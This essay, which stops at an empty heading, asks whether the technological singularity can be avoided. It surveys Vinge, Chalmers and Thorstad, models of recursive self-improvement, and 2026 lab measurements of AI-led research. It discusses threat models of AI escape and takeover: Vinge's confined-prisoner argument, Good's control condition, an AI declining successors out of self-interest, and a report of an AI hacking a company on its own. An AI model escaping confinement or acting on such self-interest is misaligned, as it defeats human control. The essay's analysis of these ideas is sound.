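# Can the technological singularity be avoided? Inevitability, complexity and human control

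## What the singularity is and what it would mean to avoid it

The technological singularity is the hypothetical creation of an intelligence greater than any human's, followed by change so rapid that nobody living beforehand could predict where it would lead. Most discussion assumes that this intelligence would be artificial. The term "superintelligence" usually means an artificial intelligence (AI) system that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually every intellectual task. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who popularised the term "singularity", thought in 1993 that people could not avoid the event if it was possible at all.

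People who call the singularity inevitable are claiming that AI research is like a river that will eventually reach the sea. Dams can change the river's route and delay its arrival, perhaps for a very long time, but they can't prevent it. Whether AI research is like this is a separate question from how much people could redirect or delay it, and much of the disagreement over inevitability comes from confusing the two.

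### Where the idea came from

The word "singularity" came into the subject through *John von Neumann*, Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs could not go on as people had known them. He gave the matter one sentence, which does not mention intelligent machines.

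Alan Turing expected in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and would at some stage take control, according to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, then explained how machines could outstrip people. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is often left out, as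 it is when Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, and the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quote the passage.

According to his own bibliography, Vinge first used the word "singularity" in print in a 1983 opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*. He made the full argument ten years later at a symposium sponsored by NASA. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) lists four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge expected one of them to succeed within thirty years, based on the steady progress of computer hardware. He added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

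### Three meanings of the word

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, sorted the uses of "singularity" into three schools in an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). The first holds that technological change accelerates because technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change in the near future. The second describes Good's intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems design better AI systems, faster each time. The third, which Yudkowsky credits to Vinge, holds that people can't predict what anything cleverer than they are will do. To know where a chess computer will move, for example, a person would have to play as well as the computer does.

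Yudkowsky argued that the modest versions of these claims support one another while the ambitious versions conflict. Extending a smooth curve of computing power to 2099, for example, conflicts with a strict limit to prediction, which rules out such forecasts, and with an intelligence explosion, which would break the steady pace. Sandberg found nine meanings in the literature and noted that Vinge had used several. One is a "complexity disaster", in which growing interconnection raises both the rewards and the instability of a system until it reaches a crisis. Another is infinite progress in a finite time, which hardly anyone defends. In this case, if machines double their speed with every two years of their own working time, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and infinitely many doublings fit within four years. Chalmers says that physics would stop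 the process well short of infinity.

What people would have to do to avoid the singularity depends on what the word means. Avoiding accelerating change would require slowing technology in general, while avoiding an intelligence explosion would only require keeping machines from taking over the design of better machines. The limit to prediction comes with greater-than-human intelligence, so nobody could avoid it separately. Vinge held that superhuman intelligence was essential to the singularity, and that without it the world would merely get a glut of technical riches. His definition, greater-than-human intelligence and the rapid, unpredictable change that follows, is the one that fits his question of whether the singularity can be avoided.

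People who announce the singularity today are often less exact. In July, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, one of the leading AI companies, claimed that it had arrived (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). In December he placed humanity "on the eve of the singularity" (Tom Sanders, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, 2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of the rival company Anthropic, told an audience of economists and bankers in October that its early stages were under way (*In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, 2026). Altman's conflicting statements show that the singularity has no agreed threshold, as Sanders remarks.

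The progress these men see is real. Their companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, and train it with enormous amounts of computing power (compute) from specialised chips. In December 2026 the strongest systems work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision, alone or in large teams. They often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, they write most of the code at the leading companies, and they have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. In July, according to ABC News, OpenAI's technology hacked another company on its own. People still direct most of the research that produces the next generation of systems, so the loop Good described is not complete.

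### Vinge's argument

Vinge made his case in a few paragraphs under the heading "Can the Singularity Be Avoided?". It comes to four premises.

1. The singularity may be impossible.
2. If it is possible, competition will bring it about.
3. Neither confinement nor built-in rules will hold a superhuman machine.
4. People can still set the initial conditions.

Vinge fairly presented the case that the singularity is impossible. He cited the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle, who had argued against thinking machines, and described a 1992 workshop whose participants disagreed about the raw computing power of the brain. Most thought computers were ten to forty years behind it. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people suppose, in which case the machines of 1992 might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If the singularity could not happen, Vinge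 expected hardware improvements to begin leveling off early in the 2000s because nobody could automate the design work that further improvement required. Progress would then stop well short of the singularity.

Vinge's argument that the singularity is inevitable depends mostly on its premise about competition. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He thought this would hold even if all the world's governments understood the threat and were in deadly fear of it. His reasoning is a good objection to one country stopping alone, but it doesn't support this broader claim. If all governments stopped together and could check on one another, the "someone else" would have to be a government that cheated or a private group, and it would have to escape detection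 by all the others. Whether it could then build a superintelligence depends on how much compute, money and talent the job takes.

Vinge used a thought experiment to argue against confinement. The nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler had argued that people could lock up a superhuman machine, examine its results and use them safely. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being the prisoner, with jailers who think a million times more slowly. One minute for the jailers would be almost two years for the prisoner, who he thought would surely find a way out. He also regarded speed alone as the weak form of superhumanity. In his view, a dog's mind that ran very fast for a thousand years might never arrive at a human insight, and strong superhumanity would exceed people as people exceed dogs. The thought experiment assumes that the prisoner wants to leave, and Vinge gave no argument that a machine must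 want to.

He objected to built-in rules for a different reason. He believed that any rules strict enough to work would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, and that competition would then favour the more dangerous model. This argument also depends on the competition premise. If every builder had to accept the same rules, the safer machine would have no unrestricted rival.

Vinge called the singularity "an inevitable consequence of humans' natural competitiveness" and of what technology makes possible, but he thought that people, as its initiators, could still make some outcomes more likely than others. He compared it to an avalanche, since even the largest is triggered by small things, and admitted that the right nudge might not be obvious.

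Fourteen years later, Vinge sounded a little less certain. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) still regarded the singularity as the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the near future. But he also described a scenario in which it fails because nobody works out how to write the software, and old enthusiasts in the nursing homes of 2040 ask what happened to their singularity.

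### Chalmers and the defeaters

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step is wrong. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far above that human as the human is above a mouse. His reasoning then runs as follows:

1. Absent defeaters, AI will exist before long.
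2. Absent defeaters, AI+ will come soon after AI.
3. Absent defeaters, AI++ will come soon after AI+.
4. So, absent defeaters, AI++ will exist before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the timetable is much more cautious than Vinge's. Chalmers argued that AI will arrive because the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate, and because if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, deliberate engineering should be able to as well. For the step to AI+, he relied on extendible methods, those that their users can easily improve. Programming and machine learning are extendible, but ordinary reproduction is not, even though it produces human-level intelligence. The last step rests on his proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability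 to design intelligent systems. If a 10% gain led to a 5% gain and then to 2.5%, the explosion would fizzle out. Chalmers regarded such diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle.

He thought it more likely, though, that something would stop people or machines from using abilities they had. He defined a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. The definition has to be this narrow because, if a defeater were anything that prevents a singularity, the conclusion would be only that the singularity will happen unless something prevents it.

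Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage. Motivational defeaters are either disinclination, where people don't want to build the next machine, or active prevention, where they stop others from building it. An AI+ might also be disinclined to create a successor, either because its designers made it so or because it could see that a successor would not be in its interest. In the river comparison, a drought is a situational defeater and a dam is active prevention, but nothing corresponds to disinclination. This biases the comparison in Vinge's favour, because water runs downhill by itself, whereas people have to do AI research, pay for it and supply it with chips, at least until machines can do all of that themselves.

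Chalmers considered motivational defeaters the most likely kind. He wrote that active prevention of AI or AI+ by legal, financial or military means was "entirely possible", though it was not obvious that it could succeed indefinitely. When he raised the subject at the US military academy at West Point, the cadets and staff agreed that the United States would not try, since prevention at home would only make it more likely that a foreign power developed the technology first. This one conversation proves little about what a government would do, but it shows how readily people in the military arrive at Vinge's reasoning.

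In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his later answer to 26 commentaries, Chalmers considered an "AI Nanny", suggested by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. This would be an AI+ that watched for further attempts to build AI+ and blocked them until people understood the risks. Chalmers worried that because a nanny is harder to build than an ordinary system of equal intelligence, a more intelligent ordinary system would probably exist by the time the nanny was ready, and one rogue project could undo the plan. A worldwide effort with far more resources than any rival might avoid this problem, but he doubted that countries could coordinate so well. He judged it "probably inevitable" that someone would eventually produce an AI+ outside any confinement.

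### What "avoid" and "inevitable" can mean

The singularity might be avoided in four ways, and each calls for different evidence. It may turn out to be impossible, in which case nobody has to do anything. People may prevent it permanently, delay it, or steer it into a safer form. Vinge denied that prevention would work but left room for steering. He hardly discussed delay, though it may matter a great deal to people who would otherwise have no time to work out how to steer.

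Preventing the singularity permanently is much harder than delaying it. Suppose a worldwide ban on superintelligence has a 1% chance of collapsing in any given year. It would have about a 90% chance of lasting a decade, a 37% chance of lasting a century and a 5% chance of lasting three centuries. For a ban to last permanently, its annual risk of collapse would have to keep shrinking. So a person can consistently believe that people will eventually build superintelligence and that a ban would be well worth having.

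"Inevitable" can also be meant more or less strongly. An event is physically necessary if the laws of nature bring it about whatever anyone does. Almost nobody claims this for the singularity. Among Chalmers's commentators, the physicist Frank Tipler was an exception. He argued that the universe must end in a kind of collapse that only artificial intelligence could bring about, though Chalmers expected most physicists to question several of the steps. An event is practically inevitable if people could physically avoid it but certainly won't, given how people, companies and states behave. Vinge makes this claim, since his reason is human competitiveness. An event is merely likely if it could fail to happen without anything remarkable preventing it. Chalmers's own forecast was of this kind, putting the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

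The claim of practical inevitability is hard to test, because its defenders can describe any successful prevention as a delay. If the singularity has not happened by 2030, Vinge's date will be wrong, but that will not refute his argument. Evidence about the causes he relied on could test the argument, and some is beginning to appear. According to Sanders, Altman now says that governments will need to limit how fast and how far AI systems may improve themselves, and how far their intelligence may exceed people's, because things that people cannot understand may also be harder to control. The head of a competing company who asks for limits is not quite the figure Vinge had in mind, though asking for them does not mean that Altman has stopped competing.

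Whether the singularity can be avoided depends on several open questions. Would technical or economic limits break the loop in which machines improve machines? If research continues, will every possible technology eventually be built, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom has conjectured? Are companies and states really unable to stop developing AI, even when each would prefer that all of them did? Have people ever held back a technology they badly wanted, and could they do so with one that consists of software and chips? If nothing prevents the singularity, can people meet Good's forgotten condition and keep control of a machine whose workings are too complex for them to understand?

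## Whether technical or economic limits would prevent it

There is no need to prevent the singularity if it can't happen, or if machines will improve too slowly for the change to deserve the name. Vinge thought that if hardware levelled off in the early 2000s because people couldn't automate its design, they would have awesome signal processing but no machine that ever "woke up". He thought this would seem like a golden age but would also be an end of progress.

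Hardware did not level off as early as predicted. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, according to the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Chipmakers sustained that growth by paying for far more research, which they can't do forever. For that growth to continue, machines will eventually have to take over the research, and the result will depend on how much each improvement helps with the next.

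### A model of the feedback loop

A simple model from the economics of growth shows when the loop produces explosive growth and when it fades. Let R be all the research done so far and A the ability of AI software, and suppose that A = R^r. Each time accumulated research doubles, ability doubles r times. Suppose also that AI does all the research, using a fixed stock of chips, at a rate equal to its ability, so that dR/dt = R^r. With R = 1 at the start, accumulated research would take one unit of time to double if the AI never improved.

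| r | Research, R | Ability, A | Time taken by the first three doublings of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 1 + t/2 | 2, then 4, then 8 |
| 1 | e^t | e^t | 0.69 each time |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 1/(1 − t)² | 0.29, then 0.21, then 0.15 |

With r = 0.5, machines keep improving themselves forever without an explosion, because ability rises only linearly. With r = 1, growth is exponential. For any r above 1, both quantities become infinite at t = 1/(r − 1), which is t = 1 for r = 2 and t = 5 for r = 1.2. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so the equation must stop describing the world before then, either because the software nears a limit or because some step too small to notice at first becomes a bottleneck.

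No AI system does all its own research yet, so the estimates of r come from software that people wrote. In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, of the research group Epoch AI, put r slightly below 1 for the chess program Stockfish and above 1 for some other kinds of software, with wide margins of error. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 with a middle value of 1.2. The loop fades at the bottom of that range and blows up before t = 0.4 at the top.

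More data of the same kind may not narrow the range much. Companies added researchers and chips at the same time, so it is hard to tell which produced the gains. The value of r could also fall as researchers use up the easy improvements, in which case an explosion might start and then stop.

### Thorstad's five objections

Thorstad grants that AI may come near human intelligence, but doubts that it will then improve fast enough, for long enough, to become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

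Thorstad first argues that claims of explosive growth in intelligence need extraordinary evidence, because fast growth usually slows down. If intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, but the model in Bostrom's 2014 book produces one in under eighteen months and reaches infinity at eighteen. A famous 1960 model extrapolated the accelerating growth of world population to an infinite number of people by 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

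This is a good reason to start out sceptical, but it counts mainly against a very fast explosion. A thousandfold increase over twenty years would still produce machines far more intelligent than people. Chalmers allowed decades for each step of his argument, so his conclusion does not depend on a faster increase.

Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. Drug research yielded more than forty approved drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Research productivity in chips fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad adds that using machines as researchers won't help, because the problems themselves get harder.

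He is right that productivity fell, but the chip figures don't support his conclusion. Chip capacity doubled about every two years, or about 21 times over those 43 years. To keep this up, the industry increased its research effort eighteen-fold, or about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of capacity. If chips had been designing chips, and doubling capacity had been equivalent to doubling the workforce, r would have been about 5. Productivity also falls in the feedback model, whatever r is, because the proportional gain from one more unit of research is r/R and R keeps growing. The loop still accelerates if the AI workforce grows faster than ideas get harder to find.

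Thorstad also objects that doubling the transistors on a chip may not help research as much as doubling the number of researchers. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential increases in compute have produced at best linear gains in performance. If intelligence had grown as fast as transistor counts, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which Thorstad finds implausible.

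However, whether progress is "linear" depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, with each 400 points multiplying the stronger player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. The feedback model requires an estimate of how much a better AI system speeds up research, not a scale of intelligence. Thorstad makes a related complaint about Chalmers, who supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average human. That comparison is a single data point from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easiest discoveries.

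Hardware also faces physical and economic limits. The transistors in the best chips are about ten atoms across, packing them closer makes them overheat, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. But AI can improve itself to some extent through software on existing chips. The human brain runs on about twenty watts, which shows that physics allows human-level intelligence on very little power, though not how far above that level software could go.

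Bottlenecks are the hardest of the five to answer. If nine-tenths of a process becomes infinitely fast and the remaining tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Thomas Kwa, of the AI evaluation group METR, applies this to programming. If non-coding work is a strict bottleneck and used to take half the time, even infinitely fast coding can only double the output. There is some evidence of this in ordinary software companies. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a study that Ars Technica covered in October found that coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because human review absorbed the gains.

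A tenfold limit on how much progress can speed up would rule out runaway acceleration, but it would still allow ten years of progress in one year. The limit could also rise if AI systems learned to do the reviewing.

### Whether scarce compute would choke the loop

The most likely bottleneck is compute. AI researchers learn largely by training models and seeing what happens, and each experiment uses chips for hours or weeks. If a million automated researchers had to share the chips used by a thousand human researchers, they would spend much of their time waiting to run experiments.

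How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists express with a number, ρ. If the two inputs count equally, the rate of research is (½A^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where C is compute. If C stays at 1 while A grows without limit, research can speed up at most 2-fold when ρ = −1 and 32-fold when ρ = −0.2. When ρ is zero or above, there is no ceiling. But at zero the rate is √(AC), so r has to exceed 2, not 1, for growth to be faster than exponential.

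In another 2025 essay for Forethought, Davidson argued that compute would probably not stop an explosion in its early stages. Researchers with far more time to think could choose better experiments, run them on smaller models and abandon the bad ones early. More efficient software would also reduce the compute each experiment needs. Sceptics answer that methods which work on small models often fail on large ones. If so, the important experiments have to grow with the largest models, which uses up the compute that more efficient software saves.

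In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated how far compute and labour had replaced each other at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their basic model, the two inputs were substitutes, which would allow an explosion. In a model that used the same data but accounted for the growing size of the largest AI models, they were complements, which would prevent one. Whitfill and Ho later argued in an essay for Epoch AI that experiments are needed to inform the debate.

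The companies' publications since then leave the matter open. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described compute as a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since January 2025, but they also had many more chips. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that METR, which spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, another name for the loop.) Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, so outsiders can't check it.

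### How much of the research AI now does

Three sets of measurements came out this autumn, one on who does the work, one on how often the agents succeed, and one on how fast the models improve.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, measures AI's role in AI research and development on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. The company estimates that its model Claude "led" about 26% of this work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

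IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, messages and documents for July and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the grade, so the model was grading its own contribution. Even if the grades are fair, the share of work Claude leads doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If those tasks used to take 26% of everyone's time and now took none, research would go about 1.35 times as fast, plus whatever Claude's help adds on the other tasks.

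OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, *The jagged frontier*, published in November, estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of the assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so the success rate would probably be lower for research as a whole.

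OpenAI's September figures support the same conclusion. Its agents put in 3.1 workdays for every workday put in by a human, but that ratio measures only effort. People had to step in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind these numbers.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses OpenAI's data to challenge the many forecasts that rely on how long a task an AI system can complete with 80% reliability. Naam extended METR's benchmark results to September and got 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the figure of about twelve minutes for real work inside OpenAI. He addresses several objections, including that some of the real tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic may be ahead. Still, the gap is too large to treat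 benchmark hours as hours of research.

In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's survey of how staff used its models was weak evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people answer such questions badly. To estimate how fast Anthropic was improving its models, METR's staff later interviewed employees and examined internal data for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that the pace was probably about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

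The public evidence for this is weaker than the headline suggests. It rests on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores since October 2025 rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, fitted the points quite well with a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. METR saw more evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

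### Why a faster company is not yet an explosion

Even if METR is right and Anthropic's research does go twice as fast, a single jump in speed is compatible with an r of 0.5. In an explosion, each doubling of ability takes less time than the last. Handing tasks from people to machines speeds up research while the handover lasts, whatever r is. That gain ends when no tasks are left to hand over, and only then does r determine whether progress accelerates or fades.

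The acceleration is nonetheless large by Anthropic's own standards. The company's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks that Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agrees that they posed little risk of catastrophe. Nobody knows whether the acceleration will compound. If it does, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, according to Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its assessment.

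The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, thinks technical and economic limits probably won't prevent a singularity. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's figures to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

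The group reached these dates by several methods. Extending the trend in how much staff say AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028, and extending the trend in Anthropic's automation levels gives late 2027. The group's own model gives February 2027 when restricted to runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now. Requiring those runs to also match a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May moves the date later. The dates are fairly close, but several of the methods use data from the same company, and they extend trends that are only months old. The group published quickly and warned of possible errors in its modelling.

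Its earlier forecasts changed a good deal. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. They expected the growth of compute and staff to slow. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) hardly changed the forecasts. In November, METR's report, most of whose key evidence is secret, shifted them more than any other source did. Forecasts that move this much on one report are not precise, but they show that people who have changed their minds in both directions no longer expect technical limits to hold for long.

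All the November dates assume that nobody substantially slows the research on purpose. Lifland and colleagues want the companies to slow it substantially, starting with an industry-wide pause.

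## Whether every possible technology eventually gets built

People who expect machines to take over AI research soon usually accept that a deliberate slowdown could delay this, though some think delay is all it could achieve. Technological determinism is the view that human choices barely alter how technology develops. If it is true, people who refuse to build a superintelligence can affect when it arrives and who builds it, but not whether anyone does.

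### The completion conjecture

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, proposed a cautious version of this idea, the Technological Completion Conjecture. It holds that people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology", provided that "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease". A technology is possible in this sense if the laws of physics and the available materials allow it. The conjecture covers capabilities such as flight, but not every design of aeroplane.

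Bostrom pointed out that the conjecture could be false. Some possible technology might be so hard to develop that people would never manage it. People might also never develop a technology that they could, even though research in general continued. A ban on superintelligence that held forever while other research continued would make the conjecture false in this second way, so citing the conjecture as proof that such a ban must fail assumes the point in dispute.

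He expects neglected technologies to arrive anyway because general progress makes them easier to develop. People may reach a capability by an indirect route, or their knowledge and instruments may improve until even a tiny effort is enough. Suppose a project costs $1 billion today and the cost halves every two years. It will cost about $1 million in twenty years and about $1,000 in forty. A ban that at first had to stop only governments and large companies would by then have to stop almost anyone. Falling costs therefore raise the yearly risk that a ban will collapse. But people lower costs by doing research, so a ban broad enough to cover some of that research would slow the fall.

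The condition is easy to meet. People who want to stop one line of research rarely want to stop medicine, chemistry and computing as well, so research as a whole would go on, and the conjecture predicts that someone would eventually obtain the forbidden capability. A catastrophe is more likely to stop research altogether. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, correctly judged a warning of five incoming American missiles to be a false alarm. If he had reported an attack, a nuclear war might have followed and stopped most research for generations. Whether the condition holds therefore depends partly on which technologies people obtain first and what they do with them.

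The claim that a technology will eventually be built is also much weaker than the claim that it will be built soon. Bostrom gave no dates, and noted that it can be hard to know where a traveller will be after an hour but easy to know where the journey will end. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives the example of Charles Babbage, who designed a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s. Engineers had built most of it by 1991, although engineers in Babbage's day could probably have done so. A delay of about 170 years is consistent with the conjecture, but nobody alive in the 1820s lived to see the machine built.

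Sandberg says the conjecture can't be strictly true, because there are more possible machines than any civilisation could build with finite time and matter. He finds this objection uninteresting and cares more about whether an advanced civilisation could obtain any significant capability if somebody wanted it. A civilisation that knew how to build a superintelligence would meet this standard even if it never built one. Sandberg takes little comfort from this, since the person who wanted it might need only a small group, or nobody else at all. He thinks that the conjecture, if true, would give people access to world-ending technologies, and that this is a good reason to work together to make it false.

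### The roaring stream

In October 2025 the founders of Mechanize, a company that works on automating labour, made a much bolder claim. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argued in *The future of AI is already written* that physical constraints and economic incentives have already roughly fixed the course of civilisation, so people will develop much the same technologies in much the same order and manner whatever they choose. They too used the comparison with a river, calling humanity "a roaring stream flowing into a valley".

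Their argument begins with the fact that inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could make a telescope before people had learned to grind lenses. Once the earlier inventions exist, the next one tends to follow quickly, and often more than one person makes it. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough compute to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained the model in 2022.

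Barnett and colleagues also compare societies that had no contact with one another. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately from Europe for over 10,000 years, yet both the Aztecs and the Spanish had irrigation, cities with street grids, taxes, a hereditary nobility and the concept of zero. From this comparison, they conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which societies find rather than choose. They expect that every attempt to prevent a technology will fail if it gives its users a quick and overwhelming advantage. They don't think human cloning or nuclear power refutes this, because cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage and nuclear power has substitutes.

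The essay ends with an invitation to apply for a job at Mechanize, which is a reason to read it carefully but doesn't make the argument wrong.

### What multiple discovery shows

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. At least six men claimed to be the first to apply electricity to the railway, and Ogburn and Thomas asked whether the electric railway was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed. The sociologist Robert Merton later argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern and that discoveries made only once are what need explaining.

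The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2009) gathered much of this evidence in *Progression of the Inevitable*. He explained that a list of known cases must be too short because researchers often drop their work when someone else publishes the result. If a third person finds the result later, historians count it as confirmation. This is sensible, but it makes Merton's claim hard to test, since publishing a discovery destroys most of the evidence that others were about to make it.

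The psychologist Dean Simonton combined Ogburn and Thomas's list with several others, for a total of 1,546 cases. He compared how many discoveries had two discoverers, three, four and more. According to Kelly, the counts fitted a Poisson distribution, the pattern that appears when many people each have a small, independent chance of success. Its shape depends only on the average number of people who make each possible discovery in a given period.

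| Average number of discoverers | Nobody | One person | Two people | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 8% | 1% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 18% | 8% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 22% | 58% |

Kelly counts the fit as evidence that discoveries are inevitable and discoverers interchangeable. But a chance model also implies that people miss some discoveries. If possible discoveries have an average of one discoverer each, people miss over a third of them, and most of those they do make have a single discoverer. Multiple discoveries outnumber single ones only if the average is above about 1.26.

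Over a longer time, the same model supports the completion conjecture. If an average of one person per generation makes each possible discovery, less than 1% of discoveries will remain unmade after five generations. This assumes that people try equally hard in every generation. If they reduced their efforts and the average fell to 0.1, about 61% would remain unmade after the same period.

The model also assumes that each person's chance is independent of everyone else's, and the argument from multiple discovery to inevitability fails because of this assumption. Suppose ten laboratories each have a 20% chance of making a certain discovery. The chance that at least one succeeds is 89%. If one laboratory quits on principle, the chance falls only to 87%, but if all ten obey the same ban, it falls to zero. Multiple discovery shows that a single inventor is replaceable, so a researcher is unlikely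 to prevent a technology by resigning. It doesn't show that a whole society cannot refrain, because in the recorded cases society was letting people try and often paying them to. The discoverers' chances were also linked because they had usually learned from the same sources. Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace, for example, both arrived at natural selection after reading the same book by Thomas Malthus.

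Later figures support the modest conclusion. In a 1974 survey of 1,718 American scientists, 46% believed someone had anticipated their work once or twice, and another 16% said it had happened at least three times. The economist Adam Jaffe studied disputes over who had invented something first. In 45% of them, both sides could prove they had a working model within six months of each other, and in 70%, within a year. These disputes can't show how common simultaneous invention is, since they arise only when two parties claim the same invention, but they show how close together rival inventors can be.

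A single person may still matter a good deal to the timing. Walter Isaacson, Einstein's biographer, thought someone else would have come up with relativity, but not for at least ten years. Kelly turns this into "maybe 10 years" and treats it as the most a genius can get ahead of the inevitable, although Isaacson gave it as a minimum. Ten years would be an enormous difference in AI, where forecasts now put superhuman AI researchers a year or two away.

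### What isolated societies have in common

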